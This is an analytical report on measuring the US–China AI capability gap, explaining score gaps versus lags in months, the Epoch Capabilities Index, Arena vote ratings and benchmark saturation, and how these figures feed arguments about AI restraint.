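# How far Chinese AI models trail American ones, and what the gap means for arguments about restraint

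## What "months behind" means and why it enters arguments about restraint

Several organisations estimate how far the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones, usually in months, and their estimates disagree. In spring 2026 the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, described the gap as "effectively closed". Within weeks CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built the model, estimated the gap at 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

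Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of test, and some from the word "behind", which can mean a difference in points or time. The time can also be measured from more than one starting date.

### The argument that the numbers serve

The figures matter outside the field because they bear on whether American developers, or their government, can risk restraint, which here means building or releasing models more slowly for the sake of safety. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, argues for slowing down but treats the American lead as the limit on how far the slowing can go. Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, quotes him saying so at the start of an essay on the subject. The argument that the lead limits restraint has four premises.

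1. The best Chinese models are *m* months behind the best American ones.
2. A given restraint would set American developers back by *n* months.
3. If *n* is larger than *m*, China takes the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that the restraint was supposed to reduce.

By this reasoning, the United States should refuse any restraint that would delay it by more months (*n*) than its rival trails (*m*). Its lead of *m* months is also its safety margin, the longest it could slow down for safety before the rival caught up.

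Tests of models can inform premise 1. The value of *n* in premise 2 depends on the kind of restraint. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power developers spend on it, while they keep deploying existing models. A developer that works at three quarters of full speed for a year loses three months. Holding back a finished model for three months also delays its public release by three months, so *n* is the same, but this differs from pacing because the developer's own researchers have the better model in the meantime.

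Some of the hoped-for benefits also need a large *n*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that "an extra year or two" for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If *m* is eight months, even one year is too long by premise 3, at least if China does not join the slowdown.

Premise 3 holds only if Chinese developers keep their pace when American ones slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes this as a common intuition and disputes it. Chinese developers benefit a good deal from working behind a leader, for instance through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so a slower leader gives them less to learn from.

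Premise 4 is a judgement about politics and danger that no benchmark can settle. Anthropic states flatly that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, "must lead in AI development and deployment". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that this is more assertion than demonstration. He asks which capabilities they must lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. Qian asked people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and got no clear answer. Parrack would give *m* a much smaller part in the argument, arguing that the American advantage that matters is about nine times the computing power, not a few months of research.

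So even an accurate figure for *m* would not settle the argument about restraint. An inaccurate one can still lead to the wrong conclusion, because every restraint fails the test at *m* = 0 and many pass at *m* = 8.

### Score gap and lag

"The gap" can mean two different quantities. The score gap is the difference, in points, between the best American and best Chinese scores on the same test at the same date. The lag, which is the lead from the American side, is the number of months between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. On a chart of scores over time, the score gap is the vertical distance between the two countries' curves and the lag is the horizontal distance.

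They can move in opposite directions. Here are invented results on a test with a maximum of 100 points:

| Month | American best | Chinese best | Score gap | When the American best stood at the Chinese score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 20 points | month 0 | 6 months |
| 12 | 80 | 60 | 20 points | month 6 | 6 months |
| 18 | 86 | 70 | 16 points | month 9 | 9 months |
| 24 | 90 | 80 | 10 points | month 12 | 12 months |

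Between month 12 and month 24, the score gap halves but the lag in months doubles. This is because the American curve has flattened, so a gain of a few points takes many months. China would therefore seem to be catching up if judged by score but falling further behind if judged by months.

When American progress speeds up, the score gap can widen even as the lag in months shrinks. Suppose the best American score rises one point a month and China is eight months behind, a gap of 8 points. If the American pace then rises to three points a month and China's lag falls to four months, the gap grows to 12 points.

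Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the gap in both months and points. On its index of general capability, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. An earlier edition gave three months and about 7 points. These figures compare open-weight and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones, but the two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

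The gap for a single model can also look very different depending on whether it is measured in months or in points. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The American model GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which compiled these figures, cautions that the lag in months describes the gap at GLM-5.2's own level, not the distance to the absolute frontier.

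### The formula behind the scores

Many of the scores in this field come out of one formula, which psychologists first used for exams. In the version that CAISI uses, it reads:

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. *p* depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If they are equal, the model succeeds half the time; if ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time.

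Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method, starts from a table of which model solved which task and finds the abilities and difficulties that together fit it best, so nobody has to decide in advance which tasks are hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), applies nearly the same formula to scores on whole benchmarks and adds a number for how steeply each benchmark's score rises with ability. *Messier* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, fits the formula without that number to its own collection of results. It ranks 74 models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is some reassurance about the order, but a lag also depends on how far apart the models are, which a rank correlation does not test.

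An Elo-type score, adapted from chess ratings, uses the same curve on a different scale. One unit of θ multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, while 400 Elo points multiply them by ten, so one unit of θ equals about 174 points. CAISI publishes its results on this scale. A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds, so the stronger model solves about three in four of the tasks on which the weaker model has an even chance. When the scores come from users' votes, the rival model's rating replaces δ, and *p* becomes the chance that users prefer one model's answer to the other's.

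The scale has no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every model and every task would leave all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0. The gap between two models is therefore meaningful in points but not as a percentage.

The S-shape also explains why raw percentages tend to converge. Suppose a test's tasks are all equally hard, a Chinese model's ability equals their difficulty, and an American model is one unit stronger. The models score 50% and 73%. If both improve by three units, they score 95% and 98%. The gap in scores shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3, even though the American model is still one unit stronger.

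The formula contains no dates, so a gap in points has to be converted to months. One way is to divide the gap by the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues put that pace at 0.55 of their units a year and found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months. The other way is to compare the models' release dates.

### From GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which some outlets now call SpaceXAI. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). The table leaves out many releases. Most of its dates up to December 2025 come from Epoch AI's data, and most of the later Chinese dates come from The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

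| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek-R1 |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | |
| July 2025 | | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
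| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | |
| April 2026 | | DeepSeek V4 |
| June and July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba, preview) |
| August and September 2026 | Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |

No Chinese model matched GPT-4 on Epoch's index until May 2024. The gap then shrank abruptly, with DeepSeek publishing R1 only about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value, according to Stanford HAI. Qian thinks many people still haven't gotten over that shock.

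Kimi K3 was probably China's high point in 2026. In July Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By September it had dropped to ninth as newer American models came out. In October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's separate index of cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Two ways to count the months

An analyst can measure the gap in two ways from the same scores and dates. The catch-up lag is the time between a past American model and the first Chinese model to match it. The current lag is the time since American models first reached the level of today's best Chinese model.

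Epoch AI puts the catch-up lag for GPT-4 at 14 months. *How far behind are open models?* counts R1 as the match for o1-preview, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. Both are clean measurements, but a catch-up lag can be measured only after a model has been matched. In Epoch's December 2025 data, o3 scored 146.8 and the best Chinese models about 145.3. o3 was by then eight months old, so its lag was at least eight months, but nobody could tell how much longer it would be. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer and stronger, were also unmatched, so their lags couldn't be measured either. An average over matched models alone leaves out the cases that are taking longest, so it will tend to be too short.

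The current lag can always be calculated, but analysts count from different dates. CAISI counted from the release of GPT-5, the American model that performed most like DeepSeek V4 Pro, and got a lag of about eight months. Epoch takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts back to the last day on which the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

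These rules can give quite different answers for the same facts. If a Chinese model drew exactly level with GPT-5 in mid-April 2026, counting from GPT-5's release would give a gap of a little over eight months. But on Epoch's December scores, the best American model stayed within a point of GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, so Epoch would count from that date and get just under five months.

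The current lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a month every month between Chinese releases and drops when a better Chinese model appears. Both ways of counting usually start from public release, so they miss anything a developer has built but not released. This matters more when restraint is already under way. Parrack lists a cancelled release among the setbacks that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

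The useful number for a decision about restraint is how long today's best American model will stay unmatched. This catch-up lag can't be measured until a Chinese model matches that model, so people use the current lag instead. That works if both countries keep progressing at their old speeds. But if the current lag is six months and American progress ran at twice its former pace over those months, a Chinese developer still working at the former pace would need twelve months to reach today's American best.

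## Composite capability indices

A composite index merges the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. Scores on any single benchmark eventually bunch together near 100%, so analysts need a composite index to compare two countries over several years. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose and has used it to estimate that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months.

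### How Epoch AI builds the index

The index is built from scores on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the staff look for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and still hard enough to separate the best models. They run some of the tests themselves and take other scores from independent leaderboards and, mainly for older benchmarks, from developers' own reports. Developers can leave out unflattering results, so the staff's tests and the independent leaderboards provide a partial check on those reports. Every benchmark must have a score between 0 and 1, which rules out Elo-type scores.

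A model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its results fall between 0.1 and 0.9. A result of 0.99 shows that the model is well above the level of the test but gives little idea how far above.

No model has a score on every test, so the index has to link tests through the models that have scores on more than one. Suppose models A and B have scores on an easy test, and B and C have scores on a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two results show how much harder the second test is, which puts A and C on the same scale. The ECI makes all such links at once with the logistic formula from the previous section.

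Benchmarks also differ in slope, the steepness with which scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (machine-learning programming) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles):

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point difference in ECI corresponds to a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. A large gap on one benchmark and a small gap on another can therefore reflect the same difference in capability.

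The fit produces a range of plausible scores for each AI model. Epoch AI publishes the mean, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true score if the statistical model is right. The fit doesn't use release dates, countries or computing power, so the scores don't assume a Chinese lag.

In the last step, Epoch AI stretches and shifts all the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's June 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The choice of these two anchors is arbitrary, and Epoch AI may reconsider it. The anchors' scores are fixed, so they have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Scores further from the anchors are less precise. In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, the interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5.

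Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. This relationship may not still hold at a score of 160.

The index isn't wholly independent of the companies it ranks. In introducing the method, Ho discloses that Google DeepMind funded the work and that DeepMind researchers took part.

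### The seven-month average

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures are based on scores from January 2023 to December 2025.

The seven-month average over the three years therefore covers two rather different periods. The maximum lag was the time it took for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, and the lags in 2025 were much shorter, so it would be a mistake to read the average as the lag in 2026.

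DeepSeek-V3.2 illustrates how the lag is calculated for a single model. DeepSeek released it on 1 December 2025, and it scores 144.6 (interval 141.0 to 147.2) in Epoch AI's table for that month. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 passed that score on 16 April 2025, so DeepSeek-V3.2's lag is 7.5 months.

The interval makes this figure quite uncertain. If the true score was 141.0, the first American model at that level was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and the lag was 11.5 months. If it was 147.2, the lag was just under six months, counting from o3-pro, which scores 148.8 in another Epoch AI table of about the same date. This range is rough because it treats the American scores as exact, when they are also uncertain.

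DeepSeek-V3.2's score has also changed since. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. By September 2026 DeepSeek-V3.2 stood at 146.5, within a point of o3, which remained the American leader until o3-pro came out on 10 June 2025. Measured from that date, the lag is 5.7 months. A revision of less than two points therefore shortened the lag by nearly two months.

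### Why one Chinese model seems to beat the minimum

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8, was then a little over three months old, so the gap looks shorter than the four-month minimum.

Part of the explanation is that o3 led Qwen by 1.5 points, more than Epoch AI's one-point allowance for a match. The last American leader that Qwen had matched was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.0. Google DeepMind released that model on 25 March 2025, four months before Qwen came out.

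This works only if the count starts on the day Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Epoch AI's written rule starts it on Gemini's last day as leader, just before o3 appeared, which gives 3.3 months. The same rule gives barely one month for DeepSeek-R1, because OpenAI had released the stronger o1 five weeks earlier. Counting from the release of o1-mini, the last leader that R1 matched, gives 4.3 months.

So the published minimum was probably calculated from release dates rather than by the written rule. But even by release dates, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B would have a lag below the minimum, because when it came out in September 2024 it was within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then three months old. The discrepancy doesn't discredit the index, but it means that the counting method alone can change a lag by one to three months.

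scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains why no method is clean. Developers release models in jumps, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. Counting from the American model just above it makes the lag too short, and counting from the one just below makes it too long. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the scores and measure the lag against the line.

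### The lag on the scores of September 2026

The table gives newer lags by both methods, based on Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, for a selection of Chinese models that set a national record. The trend line is Epoch's own fit to American record-holders since September 2024, and it rises by 14 points a year.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Score gap to the American best | Lag by the written rule | Lag by the trend line |
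|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 points | 1.1 months | 2.2 months |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 points | 3.3 months | 4.1 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 points | 5.7 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 points | 5.7 months | 7.3 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 points | 5.0 months | 7.6 months |
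| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 points | 5.2 months | 6.4 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 points | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |

By either method, China came closest with R1 in January 2025. The lag then grew for about a year. Kimi K3 narrowed it but didn't get as close as R1 had.

These are lags on the day of release, when they are shortest. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when Moonshot AI released it, and 7.7 months behind by the end of March, just before Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus overtook it. Kimi K3's lag had grown to 5.9 months by 1 September. From 1 January to 1 September 2026, the daily lag averaged six months by the written rule, or a little over seven if counted from the release of the last American model matched.

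Kimi K3's interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so under the written rule its lag at release could have been anywhere from just under three months to just over five. But there is little doubt that American models lead, because no Chinese model has held the highest score on any date in the table, and Kimi K3's interval barely touches that of Claude Fable 5.

Between early May 2024 and late April 2026, China's lag shortened because the American frontier sped up, while the gap in scores stayed almost the same. In early May 2024, just before DeepSeek released its V2 model, the best American score was 10.6 points above the best Chinese one, and the lag was 14 months. In late April 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the score gap was 10.7 points, but the lag was only five months. Epoch AI puts progress at 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for reasoning models. An earlier Epoch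 AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates it at 90%.

The release of GPT-5.5 Pro also shows that the current lag can miss growth in the American lead. The release widened the score gap from 7.6 points to 10.7, but the lag stayed at five months because it measures how long ago American models reached the Chinese model's score. The score gap therefore also matters to anyone who uses the lag as a safety margin, since a Chinese developer has to close all of it to catch up.

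### Why four months is probably too short for 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI published the comparison that put open-weight models four months and 8 points behind closed ones. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because at 14 points a year, 8 points of progress takes almost seven months. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart.

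Most of the mismatch comes from a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark results and refitted the index to each one. If an open-weight model came out ahead of an earlier leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up. Under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

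Under the 5% rule, poorer data shorten the measured lag, because a model with a less certain score will more often come out ahead of a stronger model by chance. Four months is best read as the shortest lag that the data don't rule out, and six months as the better estimate.

The frontier took 8.5 months to gain the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or five months if we exclude the American pause that ended with Gemini 3 Pro.

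The four-month lag for 2026 is not directly comparable with the seven-month lag for 2023 to 2025, because the two figures use different matching rules and compare different groups of models. Applying the one-point rule to Chinese and American models over the same months, January to late May 2026, gives a lag of 6.2 months on Epoch AI's September scores. Most of the apparent drop from seven months to four is therefore due to the change of method.

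Not every Chinese model is open. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a paid service, and Qwen 3.6 Plus was the best Chinese model for a week in spring 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both publish some open-weight models, though these have scored well below the best Chinese ones. In early 2026, the open-weight and Chinese categories still overlapped enough that measuring the lag of either gave similar results. If Chinese developers began to keep their best models closed, the open-weight lag would grow even if China's did not.

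Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The index also covers only models with enough public results, so it misses models that leading companies hold back.

### A second index gives half the lag

The choice of index can matter more than the choice of counting rule. Artificial Analysis runs an index based on a different set of tests. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4 on that index, a lag of 3.4 months. On Epoch AI's scores, GLM-5.2 is at 152.0 and GPT-5.4 is at 156.5, and their intervals don't overlap. The written rule gives GLM-5.2 a lag of 6.9 months on those scores.

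GLM-5.2 is either three and a half or seven months behind, depending on the index. Uncertainty in the ECI is unlikely to explain a difference this large. More likely, the two indices measure different strengths, and GLM-5.2 is better at what Artificial Analysis tests. Which set of tests is more relevant depends on what the reader wants to know about the model.

Changing the tests in an index can also change the gap. An American model at 150 on the ECI and a Chinese one at 140 would differ by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI but by 20 on WeirdML. If an index simply averages percentages, replacing ARC-AGI with WeirdML would therefore shrink the gap even though neither model had changed. Scores from two versions of such an index shouldn't go into one trend. The ECI guards against this problem by estimating each test's difficulty and slope and by keeping its anchors, but this requires revising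 old scores.

### What an index can and can't answer

Some critics doubt that the units of any such scale mean much. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ. Going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, and the distances between ECI scores likewise depend on the assumptions behind the index. The essay adds that people write new benchmarks with current models in mind, so each benchmark reflects the models of its period. On this view, the 2024 acceleration might be partly a product of the tests.

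The objection affects the score gap more than the lag. Stretching the upper half of the scale would change every point gap there but not the order of the models. Apart from its one-point allowance, the written rule depends only on that order, because it uses the date when American models first outscored the Chinese one. Converting points to months with a trend line depends on the spacing between scores, so the objection applies fully to that method.

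Every calculation of the lag compares a newer Chinese model with an older American one, which can make the lag look too short. The Chinese developer has had months longer to study the published benchmarks, train for them and perhaps include their questions in the training data by accident. Epoch AI acknowledges that this kind of tuning can lead the index to overrate some models. If it overrates the Chinese model, that model appears to match an American model that is actually stronger. American developers tune their models too, but they can't have tuned the older model for a benchmark published after its release.

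A composite index is best for estimating a lag in overall performance. The ECI suggests that in mid-2026 the best Chinese models did about as well across many benchmarks as the best American models had four to eight months earlier. The index is much less informative about any particular skill. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. The case for restraint often rests on one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, and a country's lag in that skill may be longer or shorter than its lag on the index.

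## User votes and public leaderboards

Stanford HAI's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", to 2.7%, rests mainly on public votes on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models without knowing which models wrote them. About six months later Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, announced a record-low gap of 3% on LiveBench, a public leaderboard of test scores. The 2.7% figure is meaningless, and nobody can convert either percentage into a lag without more information.

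### How Arena turns votes into ratings

In spring 2023, university researchers launched a site, then called Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare AI models. A visitor types a question, and two models answer side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site picks the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors can't favour a model for its reputation. By 22 November 2026, the site's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

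Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If *R* stands for a model's rating, the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

This is the logistic curve again, written in Elo-type points. The calculation finds the ratings whose predicted win rates best fit all the votes. Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C. A is then rated 100 points above B and 200 above C, so the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared them.

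The site originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after each game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the change to the Bradley-Terry model, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues consider better for statistical estimation (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). They also explain that the site compares closely matched models more often because those comparisons are the most uncertain. The rating calculation then gives less weight to each vote on a common pairing. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses Arena's votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both are bad" votes.

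### A gap of 39 points

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the leaderboard with 1,503 points. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI put the 39-point gap at 2.7% and added that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

The scores in the same chapter give little support for the claim about trading places. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points, five fewer than OpenAI's o1, although according to another passage DeepSeek briefly surpassed the American leaders. Five points is too small a difference to show who led. In a worked example that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, the uncertainty intervals for most strong models are about 15 points wide. A gap of 39 points is probably too large to be noise. It was also nearly twice the 22-point spread among the best models of the four leading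 American developers.

The 2.7% comes from dividing 39 by 1,464, but a percentage means nothing on a scale with no natural zero. Arena multiplies its raw ratings and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, and calls this step "purely cosmetic". A different constant would have given a different percentage but the same predicted votes:

| Change to every rating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Gap as a percentage | Predicted American share of votes |
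|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |
| Add 10,000 | 11,503 | 11,464 | 0.3% | 56% |

Arena's publications use different zero points for their ratings. The worked example in *Arena-Rank* gives a May 2025 version of R1 a rating of 1,074, while the original R1 was rated about 1,400 on the public leaderboard.

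The meaningful figures are in the last column of the table. A lead of 39 points means users would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time, and leads on other dates convert the same way. The 2023 figures come from *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), and the November 2026 figures come from Arena's leaderboard.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap | American share of votes |
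|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4, over 1,300 | Under 1,000 | Over 300 | About 85% |
| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 56% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Between 1,481 and 1,493 | 34 to 46 | 55% to 57% |

The last row gives a range because no Chinese model was in the top 15. The lowest score in the top 15 was 1,493, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 1,481.

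Users strongly preferred the American model in 2023 but had almost no preference by early 2025, when R1 came out. The gap has widened a little since then, and it was about the same in November 2026 as in March.

How many months a 39-point gap represents depends on how fast the best American rating rises. It rose 98 points in the 13 months to March 2026, and at that pace 39 points is about five months of progress. It rose only 24 points over the next eight months, which would make the gap about 13 months. These estimates are rough, since each uses only two dates, but they show that a gap described as "effectively closed" can still mean a lag of more than a year.

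### What users notice

Arena says its text leaderboard shows which model is "the best at everyday chat." The conversations are mostly short. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 exchanges and prompts averaged 95 tokens (words or pieces of words).

On easy questions both models may give good answers, and the votes then split about evenly. This pulls the overall result towards 50%, even if one model is much stronger on hard questions. If users had no preference on 88% of prompts and chose the American answer every time on the other 12%, the American model would get only 56% of the votes. It would also get 56% if it were slightly better at everything, so the average doesn't show whether its advantage is small across all tasks or decisive on a few difficult ones.

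Large advances by American developers can be hard to see in the votes. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released about seven months later, had 1,502. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wasn't in the top 15, although Epoch AI's *Models* puts it first on the ECI, with Fable 5.1 second. If a Chinese model reached 1,503, we couldn't tell from the votes whether it had caught up with Anthropic's February model or its September one.

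Votes also reward style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation to estimate how much each affected votes. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Stanford HAI used ratings with this correction, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the 39 points. But Li and colleagues point out that the correction can't fully separate length from substance, because an answer may be long because it includes useful reasoning.

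Developers can also tune models to Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticises the practice of testing many variants privately and publishing only the best result. Meta alone tested 27 variants. Even if all the variants were equally good, the luckiest one would get too high a score. Singh and colleagues also found that training on more data from Arena improves results on tests derived from it. Developers in both countries have reason to use both methods, so it isn't clear whether the American lead looks too large or too small as a result.

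Chat votes mostly don't cover long tasks. When Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it scored 81 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 85 for Claude Opus 4.8. On long programming tasks it scored 13 against 26, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). A user asking for a recipe could not notice the second difference. Arena covers such work on a separate leaderboard for AI agents, which opened in June 2026 and ranks them partly by what users do, such as downloading a finished file or telling the agent to try again, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

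### Tests near their ceiling

The AI Index has also used ordinary tests to show that the gap is narrowing. According to its 2025 edition, the American lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On MMMU, which has university-level questions about images, the lead fell only from 13.5 points to 8.1.

Some of this convergence was real, since China's lag on the ECI also became much shorter in 2024. But a gap in scores also shrinks when the leading model nears the highest score possible on a test. Suppose the best American model scores 88%, the best Chinese model scores 70%, and errors in the answer key stop any model from scoring above 92%. The American model can gain at most four points, while the Chinese model can gain 22. If both keep improving, the 18-point gap will almost disappear, even if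 the American model improves faster.

Such errors are common. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine popular benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

Models with similar scores on one test can be further apart on a harder one. Two American models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, were about one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version with ten answer options per question. The American lead at the end of 2024 may therefore have been much larger than the measured 0.3 points.

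MMLU-Pro has since run into the same problem. In early 2026, just over four points separated its top 15 models, four of which were Chinese. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, ranked third, ahead of the company's GPT-5.2, which was a year newer. Because the test no longer registers a year of American progress, it can't reveal a lag of several months.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's falling percentages

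Bloomberg Intelligence uses LiveBench to compare the best American and Chinese models. By its figures, the American lead fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the lead was 6% in June. It fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

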